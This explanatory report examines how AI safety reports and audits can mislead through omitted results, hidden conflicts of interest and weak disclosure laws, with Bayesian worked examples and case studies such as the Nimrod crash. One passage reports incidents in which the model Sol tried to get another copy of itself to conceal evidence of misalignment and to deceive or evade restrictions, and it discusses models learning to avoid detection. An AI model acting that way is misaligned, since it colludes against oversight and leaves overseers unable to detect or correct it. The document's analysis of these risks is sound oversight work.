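A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, OpenAI gave o3 more computing power than Epoch AI did and reported a higher score. A higher score is more flattering in mathematics, but on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge the lower score would be. A reader who didn't know how little effort the testers had made would take that low score for the limit of what the model can do.

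Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model can fail a hacking test because it refuses to attack a computer system or because it doesn't know how. If the report omits that the testers used a version that refuses, readers will mistake refusal for inability, and anyone who later gets around the refusals will have a more dangerous model than readers expected. METR reports that OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version of Sol (apparently one without some of the usual safeguards), access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. That access is one sign of how seriously METR could test the model.

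The pass mark is also easy to leave out. METR's time horizon uses a success rate of 50%. A company that wants reliable work from a model would set a higher rate, which gives a shorter horizon. An attacker who can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once could accept a much lower rate, which gives a longer horizon. If a developer reports only that its model "did not reach" a dangerous level, the reader will probably assume a sensible pass mark but can't tell whether the developer chose one.

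### Incidents, objections and disagreement

Some reports leave out things their authors knew from outside the tests. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and about a higher rate of attempts to deceive or to get around restrictions. METR mentions these incidents but doesn't say how many there were or when they happened. Without that mention, readers would have believed that Sol misbehaved only in tests, where it could raise its score by cheating. They now know that the problem is wider, but they can't judge how serious it is.

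Authors can also leave out an objection to their own argument. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents, but it also explained why that reasoning could fail later. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. If METR had left this out, readers would have taken a later drop in incidents as good news.

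Disagreements among authors, and objections they dropped before publication, are hard to trace. If a safety case gives only the company's conclusion, most readers will think that everyone who worked on it agreed. OpenAI may have had good reasons to reject Tomek Korbak's warnings that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. But anyone relying on a claim about OpenAI's monitoring would want to know that a specialist inside the company doubted it, and why his colleagues weren't persuaded. The authors could explain this in a few sentences without naming him.

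A report that leaves out the limits of the auditor's access makes a narrow check look broad. If Transluce reported on OpenAI's released models without mentioning that it can't publish results about internal ones, readers would assume its favourable findings covered everything it had tested.

### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, had several of these omissions. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct.

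The aircraft's safety case was drawn up between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave judged that if they had done the work with proper care, they would have found the fire risk and XV230 would not have crashed.

BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These groups overlapped, since hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was in both. So BAE had failed to finish its work on at least 40% of the hazards, and possibly on nearly 70%.

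At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified, many of them with only a vague recommendation of "further work".

The project team might have found the gap, but Haddon-Cave found that it had not read BAE's reports carefully or otherwise checked the work. The team then rated the outstanding risks on what he called an unrealistic basis and wrongly classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". Anyone who later saw only that rating would have believed that someone had judged the hazard against a sensible standard.

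QinetiQ never clarified its role as adviser. It sent someone who had not been adequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and Haddon-Cave found that its staff failed to ask any intelligent questions at meetings. It later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports, which broke the relevant regulations. The signature was the most misleading part, because anyone who saw it would have believed that an outside expert had checked the work.

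Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to follow up unfinished items. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, part of the duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave said this should have been a "wake up call". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised. BAE also told reporters that the cause of the accident would never finally be determined, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

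The unfinished hazards were probably visible to anyone who worked through BAE's reports. Disclosing a problem somewhere in a long document is therefore not enough if the summary or the decision meeting gives a different impression. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists Haddon-Cave's wider complaints about military safety cases, including their length, obscure language and tendency to give "the answer desired". He recommended renaming them "risk cases". The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator created after the Review, has since found much the same problem. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* complains that too many are just a store of evidence with no coherent thread linking it to the claim. An AI developer that published hundreds of pages of test results could bury an unfinished item in the same way.

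### Counting what developers don't disclose

Nobody knows how often AI developers leave out something important, but researchers have counted some of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information. The average score was 41, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

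The title of Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), could mislead someone who reads only the title. Since the previous edition, the team had changed the list of items it scores companies on, made several items harder to satisfy, and added companies including xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney. Some of the 17-point drop in scores may therefore come from a harder test and a different group of companies.

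Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The Index team prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company that writes its own report can presumably add facts that an outsider would miss, so some differences in score may reflect willingness to take part.

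The Index does handle one tie well. Kevin Klyman, one of its authors, started work in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies it scores. The paper gives the date, explains that the scores were final before then and names the colleague who reviewed his contributions. This three-sentence disclosure lets readers judge the tie for themselves.

Even a perfect count of missing items would not measure deception, because it leaves out what readers come to believe. For example, one company might disclose 40 of the 100 items and openly refuse to discuss the rest, so its readers would know that they were missing a lot. Another might disclose 95, including a detailed account of its safety tests, but omit the one test in which its safeguards failed. The second company would score more than twice as high, even though its readers would believe they had the full picture while being wrong about the most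 important fact.

A count also gives no extra weight to the items a particular reader needs, and it leaves out facts that nobody thought to list. It is still useful, because outsiders have little to check when a company discloses little, and a low score identifies companies that could easily say more. But a low score isn't evidence that a company has deceived anyone, and a company with a high score may still have an incomplete safety case.

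### Good reasons to withhold

Some information should stay out of a public report. If a model in a safety test gives correct instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, publishing its answer would make those instructions available to anyone. A full description of how a company monitors its AI agents could help an attacker, or a later model trained on the report, evade the monitoring. Details of how a company trains its models can be very valuable to competitors.

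Test questions need protection too, because AI companies train models on text from the internet, which may include a published test or close relatives of its questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on data mixtures containing from 0% to 70% Chatbot Arena data. With the largest share, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. That objection is fair, but there is still good reason to keep questions secret, because publishing a test could ruin it for every later model.

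Each of these reasons justifies only some omissions. Danger is a reason to remove the model's answer about the pathogen, but seldom the fact that it answered correctly. Security is usually a temporary reason, because the developer can describe most weaknesses once it has fixed them. The risk that test material will leak into training data is a reason to withhold the questions and answers, but not the score, the pass mark or the number of attempts. Competitors could use a training method, but they would learn little from hearing that a model failed a safety test. The developer may want to withhold that result to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect a trade secret.

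An author who leaves out a detail can usually describe what was left out. For instance, a developer might write that it ran three tests on pathogen design, that the model exceeded the company's limit in one of them, and that it has withheld the tasks and answers because they could help an attacker. It could also say which outside body has seen them and whether that body agrees with the conclusion. Readers would then know that an unfavourable result exists, how it compares with the others and whom to ask about it, while an attacker would gain almost nothing.

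Numbering also helps. BAE had numbered the Nimrod's fire hazard H73. A one-page list of every hazard by number, each marked open or closed, would have shown the Ministry how much was unfinished without revealing any weak point in the aircraft. An AI developer could likewise number its planned tests before running them, then report whether each was completed, abandoned, or completed with the result withheld.

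Occasionally even the existence of a finding is sensitive. If a model has discovered a serious flaw in widely used software, naming the software would tell criminals where to look. The developer can still say that it is withholding one security finding until the software's maker fixes the flaw, and then publish the details. Until it does, readers have to judge the model without those details, even if the delay is justified.

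## How far a hidden tie or missing result should lower confidence

Readers should trust a favourable safety report less when they learn that its author had a stake in the conclusion or left out a bad result. They can calculate how much less with Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory. The calculation requires estimates of how likely the system seemed to be unsafe before the report came out, and of how often safe and unsafe systems get reports like this one. The figures in the AI examples below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

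### Bayes' rule and the weight of a clean report

Suppose 100 AI systems go to an independent auditor, and 20 of them are unsafe. The auditor gives a clean report (one that accepts the developer's claim that the system is safe enough) to 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. So 76 safe systems and 4 unsafe ones get clean reports. A clean report should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to 5% (4 of 80).

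Bayes' rule does the same sum with probabilities. If U means that the system is unsafe, S that it is safe and C that it gets a clean report, then:

P(U | C) = P(C | U) × P(U) ÷ [P(C | U) × P(U) + P(C | S) × P(S)]

P(U | C) is the probability that a system is unsafe given a clean report. Here it is 0.20 × 0.20 ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80), or 0.04 ÷ 0.80, which is 5%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the report, the odds were 4 to 1 that the system was safe. After a clean report, the reader multiplies these odds by the report's weight, P(C | S) ÷ P(C | U), which is the probability of a clean report if the system is safe divided by the probability of one if it is unsafe. Here the weight is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, so the odds rise to 19 to 1. Reports from an auditor who clears every system have a weight of 1, so they should not change anyone's confidence that a system is safe, however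 long and technical they are.

### A conflicted auditor

Now suppose that a conflicted auditor also clears 95% of safe systems, but clears 60% of unsafe ones.

| Who wrote the clean report | Unsafe systems cleared | Weight of the report | Chance the system is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent auditor | 20% | 4.75 | 5% |
| Conflicted auditor | 60% | 1.58 | 13.6% |
| Either, with equal probability | 40% on average | 2.38 | 9.5% |

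A reader who mistakes the conflicted auditor for an independent one will put the risk at 5% when it should be 13.6%. Both figures depend on the starting risk of 20%, but at any starting risk, the odds that the system is unsafe are three times as high after a clean report from the conflicted auditor as after one from an independent auditor. This is because the conflicted auditor clears three times as many unsafe systems.

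A reader who suspects a tie but can't confirm it might consider the two kinds of auditor equally likely, which gives 9.5%. This is slightly more than the average of 5% and 13.6% because a clean report is weak evidence that the auditor is lenient.

Even the conflicted auditor's report provides some evidence, because this auditor still catches 40% of unsafe systems. A reader who ignored the report and returned to the earlier estimate of 20% would be overcorrecting. Normally, a conflict of interest can at most cancel the reassurance a report would have given.

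The exception is a developer that chose a lenient auditor because it expected a stricter one to find fault. Suppose developers of unsafe systems hire the conflicted auditor 80% of the time, and developers of safe systems only 40% of the time. The choice of auditor alone raises the chance that the system is unsafe from 20% to 33%. The clean report lowers it to 24%, which is still above the original 20%.

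An unfavourable report can be especially convincing when the auditor has a reason to withhold it, because an auditor who is reluctant to fail anyone will also fail few safe systems by mistake. If the conflicted auditor fails 40% of unsafe systems but just 1% of safe ones, an unfavourable report raises the chance that the system is unsafe to 91%. The independent auditor fails 80% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones, so its unfavourable report raises the chance to 80%.

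### One pass or five

A missing result can lower confidence more than a hidden tie. Suppose the evidence consists of five tests with independent results, and a safe system passes each test 95% of the time while an unsafe one passes 50% of the time. The system again has a 20% chance of being unsafe.

If the developer names one test in advance, runs it and reports a pass, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to 11.6%. If the developer runs all five and picks one pass to publish, the chance falls only to about 19.5%, because an unsafe system will pass at least one of the five tests 97% of the time. A reader who knows only that the system passed a test can't tell which of these happened. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena. If a developer had that many tests to choose from, a single published pass would give practically no evidence of safety.

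A complete record can be far more reassuring. If the developer reports all five results and all are passes, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to 1.0%.

Leaving out a single failure can mislead readers badly. Suppose the system passes four tests and fails one, but the developer publishes only the passes. A reader who believes there were only four tests will put the chance that the system is unsafe at 1.9%. A reader who sees all five results would put it at 16.1%.

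These figures depend on the tests being independent, and AI tests often won't be. The testers may have used the same weak tools in all five, or the model may have recognised each one as a test and behaved well. The table shows what happens when such a shared cause makes all five results the same half the time or always.

| What the developer publishes | Independent tests | Same result half the time | Always the same result |
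| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pass, on a test named in advance | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| One pass, picked from five tests | 19.5% | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| Five passes out of five | 1.0% | 7.2% | 11.6% |

When test results are correlated, selective reporting does less harm, because a developer can't pick out a lucky pass if all the results are the same. But the full record is also less reassuring, since five perfectly correlated passes are no more evidence than one. Someone reading a report with 40 passed tests should therefore check how much the tests differ before giving weight to the number.

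### What doctors could not read about antidepressants

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured the effect of omission directly by comparing journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, state in advance how they will analyse the data, and later submit the results whatever they are. The FDA files were therefore a nearly complete record, which doctors reading the journals did not have.

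The FDA's files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies or researchers published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in articles that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 appeared as not positive. A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful, whereas the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

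In all 11 misleading articles, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the measure the company chose in advance. Nine left that result out, and two gave more prominence to a better one.

The journals also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, so that trials using different scales could be compared. The average advantage was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. In the FDA's figures, the published trials alone had an average advantage of 0.37. The missing trials therefore account for a little over half of the exaggeration (from 0.31 to 0.37), and the way the articles presented the published trials accounts for the rest.

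The drugs still beat the placebo on average, so the omissions misled doctors only about how well they worked. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had not submitted the unfavourable trials or journals had turned them down. They also note that no statistical test can reliably detect selective reporting from published results alone.

Reporting seems to have improved since. An update by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05. In between, medical journals and American law had introduced stricter rules on registering trials and reporting results. These rules may have helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs are a small sample.

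Most of a drug's trials could still go missing from the journals. For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, journals published both positive trials but none of the five negative ones. Anyone relying on the journals would have seen two successes in two trials instead of two in seven.

### When silence should count as bad news

A reader who knows that a result is missing can try to infer what it was. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that, under ideal conditions, readers should assume a missing result is the worst possible one.

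Suppose every developer has measured what share of attacks its safeguards block, and any figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Developers can publish their figure or stay silent, but they can't lie. If readers assume that a silent developer is average, they will guess 50%, and every developer above 50% will publish to get the credit it deserves. Those still silent will average 25%, so readers should lower their guess to 25%. Developers between 25% and 50% now gain by publishing too, which lowers the average for the silent ones again. This continues until only the very worst have any reason to stay silent. If this worked in practice, nobody would need a law to make developers disclose their results.

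The argument assumes that readers know the developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it fails if they don't. Suppose that 30 out of 120 developers never ran the test, and readers can't tell which ones. Those 30 will be silent however good their safeguards are, and would have averaged 50% if tested. Of the 90 that did run the test, about 30 have figures below about 33%, with an average of about 17%, and they can hide among the untested developers by staying silent. The 60 silent developers together average 33%, so a sensible reader will guess 33% for any of them, and no developer below that figure gains by publishing. The process stops there, with a third of the tested developers hiding poor results.

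Readers of AI safety cases and audits rarely know which tests a developer ran. A missing result should lower their confidence more if the developer promised to run the test or reported it for previous models.

The process also stops early if publishing harms the developer. It might help attackers, for example, or give competitors useful information. If this harm is as bad for a developer as losing 10 percentage points in readers' estimates, only developers above 20% will publish. A developer at exactly 20% does equally well either way, because publishing leaves it with 20 minus 10, and if it stays silent readers will guess 10%, the average for the silent group. That guess is right on average, but readers can't tell a developer at 19% with a sensible reason for secrecy from one at 1%.

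Developers can also benefit from silence if some readers are naive. Suppose half of readers assume 50% when a figure is missing, without thinking about why it is missing, while the other half make the best guess they can. Developers below 33% will stay silent. The careful readers will put them at about 17%, which is correct on average, but the naive readers will still assume 50%, about three times the true average.

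*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. Senders predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately, and those who expected to benefit from silence withheld more.

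The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety reports are unlikely to get much feedback either, since they seldom learn later what a developer left out. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

A conflict of interest is easier to disclose than a missing result, but people may not adjust their confidence in line with Bayes' rule when they learn of the conflict. The person who discloses it may also behave differently as a result.

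*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found problems on both sides. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers assigned 147 students to be estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each one for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more if they were accurate. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a suggested value.

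The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator's guess was, and others according to how high it was. Some estimators whose advisers were paid for high guesses did not know about this incentive. The others could read how their adviser was paid in a note in large bold type under the advice.

| What the adviser earned more for | Average suggestion | Average exaggeration |
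| --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | Over $7 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The last column compares the advisers' suggestions with their private estimates, which earned them more if accurate. Advisers with a conflict exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict.

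Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the estimator to discount their advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

A warning may not be enough to make people discount biased advice. The dissertation describes another study in which Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that the figure came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect, even though the students could win $100 for accuracy.

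Later experiments had more mixed results. FORRT lists one replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and classes it as successful. Sah again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. But she found little or no evidence that disclosure made the people they advised give higher or less accurate estimates, or discount the advice more. She says this matched the original study. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than any harm to the people they advise.

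Other researchers did not find even the first effect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deception and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Their advisers did not expect a drastic reaction to disclosure and did not think it made deception more acceptable. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, list three studies in which disclosure improved the advice (Church and Kuang; Koch and Schmidt; Sah).

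Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those three studies made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt told advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and feedback later exposed many who had gone outside it. In Church and Kuang's study, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the investor asked for one. Sah argued that disclosure reminds doctors of their duty to put patients first. But in some of her experiments, the medical advisers knew that their advice was worse for the patient, while the financial advisers could plausibly believe in theirs. Cain and Banker say that when she removed this difference, the results showed only that disclosure reduced deliberate lying in a medical setting. They think most real conflicts cause unintentional bias where the right answer is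 unclear.

Cain is defending his own experiments, but the objection doesn't depend on trusting him, because anyone can check how much the advisers knew. The objection also applies to much AI safety work, where evaluators have no known range of right answers. But AI evaluators publish reports under their own names and have reputations to protect, unlike the anonymous students in the coin-jar experiments.

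Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a coin-jar experiment. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The conclusion about competition offers little reassurance for AI, because their advisers competed to advise the people who relied on them, while AI auditors mostly compete for work from the developers they assess.

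In some studies, disclosure also made people feel pressure to follow advice they distrusted, because rejecting it might offend the adviser. Cain and Banker note that this pressure eases when people can ignore the advice privately. Most readers of a published safety report can do that, though it may be harder for an official who meets the developer every month.

Suppose disclosure makes the conflicted auditor in the example more lenient, so that it clears 70% of unsafe systems instead of 60%. After a clean report, the true chance that the system is unsafe rises from 13.6% to 15.6%. A reader who allows for the tie but still assumes the 60% rate will estimate 13.6%, two points too low. Without the disclosure, the same reader might have assumed the auditor was independent and estimated 5%, nearly nine points too low. Disclosure therefore helps readers who adjust for it, even if it makes the auditor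 somewhat worse. A reader who ignores the disclosure still estimates 5%, which is now further from the true figure.

### The missing error rates

A reader can't put real numbers into Bayes' rule because nobody knows how often auditors clear unsafe AI systems. Measuring that rate requires someone to establish independently which systems were unsafe. In Gujarat, engineering colleges provided this check by re-measuring the smoke from industrial plants. Their readings imply that auditors under the old system had cleared at least 88% of the plants that were over the limit for particles. For antidepressants, the FDA's files provided the independent check. AI has no comparable record of audits and what later proved to be true, and people do not agree on how much risk makes a system unsafe.

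Figures from other fields are a poor substitute. Cochrane's comparison of sponsored and independent drug studies combines good and bad products, but applying Bayes' rule requires a separate rate for each. The Gujarat figure is the right kind of rate, but it describes people who often made up their measurements. Without evidence, it would be unfair to assume that AI evaluators do the same.

Readers also start with different estimates of how likely a system is to be unsafe. With the invented rates for the independent auditor, a clean report should lower an estimate of 2% to 0.4%, and an estimate of 50% to 17%. Two readers who started with those estimates will still disagree about whether to release the model, even though both followed the rule correctly.

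The rule is more useful in reverse, to work out what a reader must believe to accept a conclusion. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a system is unsafe and wants it below 1% before supporting a release. If the auditor clears 95% of safe systems, a clean report is enough only if it clears fewer than about one in 26 unsafe ones. The reader can then judge whether that is plausible from evidence such as how hard the auditor tried to find faults, whether it saw every result, and how many serious problems it has caught before.

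## What developers and auditors must disclose

Readers could judge a favourable report better if they knew who paid the evaluator, what other business the evaluator does with the developer, what access the developer refused, who could change the text, and which tests the report leaves out. Some laws require developers or auditors to disclose part of this. Voluntary standards require more of adopters, and several companies have made their own promises.

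| Instrument | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | AI developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | AI developers | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | AI developers, who must hire an auditor | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Verification organisations that want state approval | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
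| California's AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Signed in September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties in the EU's AI Act |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators that adopt it | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | A promise with no legal force |

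### What developers must publish

SB 53 applies to companies that train "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties and must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

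Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report includes basic information such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

That last duty is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million to test a model for six weeks, refuses its request for monitoring records, and deletes two paragraphs from the evaluator's draft report. The developer could probably comply by writing that an outside organisation tested the model for six weeks, without mentioning the fee, the refusal or the deletion.

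The rules on redaction are better. A developer can cut material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers at least learn that something was cut, and an investigator could later check whether the reason was genuine.

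But these rules cover only documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law. They don't seem to cover cuts to a report that an evaluator publishes on its own website. So OpenAI probably would not have broken them when it kept the right to redact METR and Redwood's public summary without letting them disclose the redactions. The rules also don't help with a test result that the developer never put in the document.

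California receives some information that the public doesn't. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, developers must submit regular summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. The summaries cover models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act gives readers little beyond the documents that California requires. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and share enforcement with the attorney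 general, according to Davis Polk.

New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and send a yearly report to the attorney general. A working group advising California on AI policy also recommended outside audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither state's final law requires them.

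### What the European Union asks for

The EU relies more on its regulator and less on the public. Its AI Act puts binding duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The Code of Practice is a recognised way to meet those duties, but companies can refuse to sign it and show compliance by other means.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses serious risks. The report may be redacted only where national security law requires it. The company includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must give one of two justifications: the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any.

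The public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The European approach is more promising for finding missing test results, if the regulator has the staff to look, because officials can read the full report and ask for the rest of the results, which members of the public reading a Californian summary can't do. But the public has to trust those officials. Under the Code, outside evaluators should also have appropriate access, but it doesn't specify what that means in practice, so a developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether a six-week visit was enough.

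### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first American state to make large AI developers pay for an independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's main requirements. These include publishing a safety framework and transparency reports much like California's, with summaries of risk assessments and their results.

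The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315, makes the third-party audit mainly a compliance review. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it published the required information and followed its own safety framework. Passing the audit wouldn't show that the framework was adequate.

Under the act, a developer can't hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest in the other party". The developer can pay the auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. The act doesn't define a financial interest. The term surely covers shares the auditor owns in the developer, but it may not cover a contract to sell the developer's products. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic gives Accenture a stake in Claude's reputation, even if neither company owns part of the other. If the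 courts take "financial interest" to mean ownership, Accenture could audit Anthropic.

The act is less strict with individuals on the audit team than with the firm. The audit report must name them and disclose their conflicts of interest, along with the firm's procedures for managing conflicts. An employee who owns $1 million of the developer's shares might therefore only have to disclose them, while an audit firm that owns $10,000 of the shares would be ineligible. The act doesn't specify whether an employee's shares count as the firm's interest, though a court might decide that they do.

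The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require auditors to read material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. The act forbids retaliation against the developer's safety staff for reporting certain dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It doesn't list outside auditors among those recipients, although other whistleblower laws might protect an employee who spoke to one.

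Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. These details would help readers spot a narrow audit, but the act doesn't require a list of what the auditor requested but didn't receive.

The developer chooses the redactions and must explain them. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and their right to request the report is subject to the same redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, though the act doesn't specify how.

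Only the attorney general can sue a developer for a breach. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million would be 0.6% of annual revenue. The act sets no penalty for auditors who do poor work.

Illinois will also collect some information about who owns AI developers, which matters because an evaluator's donors may hold shares in the companies it assesses. From January 2027, a large private developer must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it. That threshold would miss many wealthy donors, because even a 1% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $10 billion. The state must publish a list of the developers that filed, but the act doesn't clearly require it to publish the owners' names.

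### California's registry and verification organisations

From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 will bar anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" unless they have joined a public registry. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can hack into a power station would not usually fit that definition, so much of the work that METR and Apollo Research do would fall outside the law.

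Where it applies, AB 1405 has the most detailed definition of independence in the three states. It bars auditors with a financial, business, employment or other tie that would "reasonably be expected to impair" their independence or objectivity. A reasonable fee alone doesn't count as such a tie. Auditors can't assess anything they materially designed, built or ran for the client. They also can't assign an audit to anyone who worked on the same subject for the client in the previous 12 months.

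The final law bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a client only while they are taking part in the client's audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor could approve a developer's safety controls and ask the developer for a job a few days later, so much of the temptation to be lenient remains.

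Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards, and the state will treat them as meeting the law's independence rules. Those standards are long established, so this isn't a loophole in itself, but they were not designed for judging whether a company can control its AI agents.

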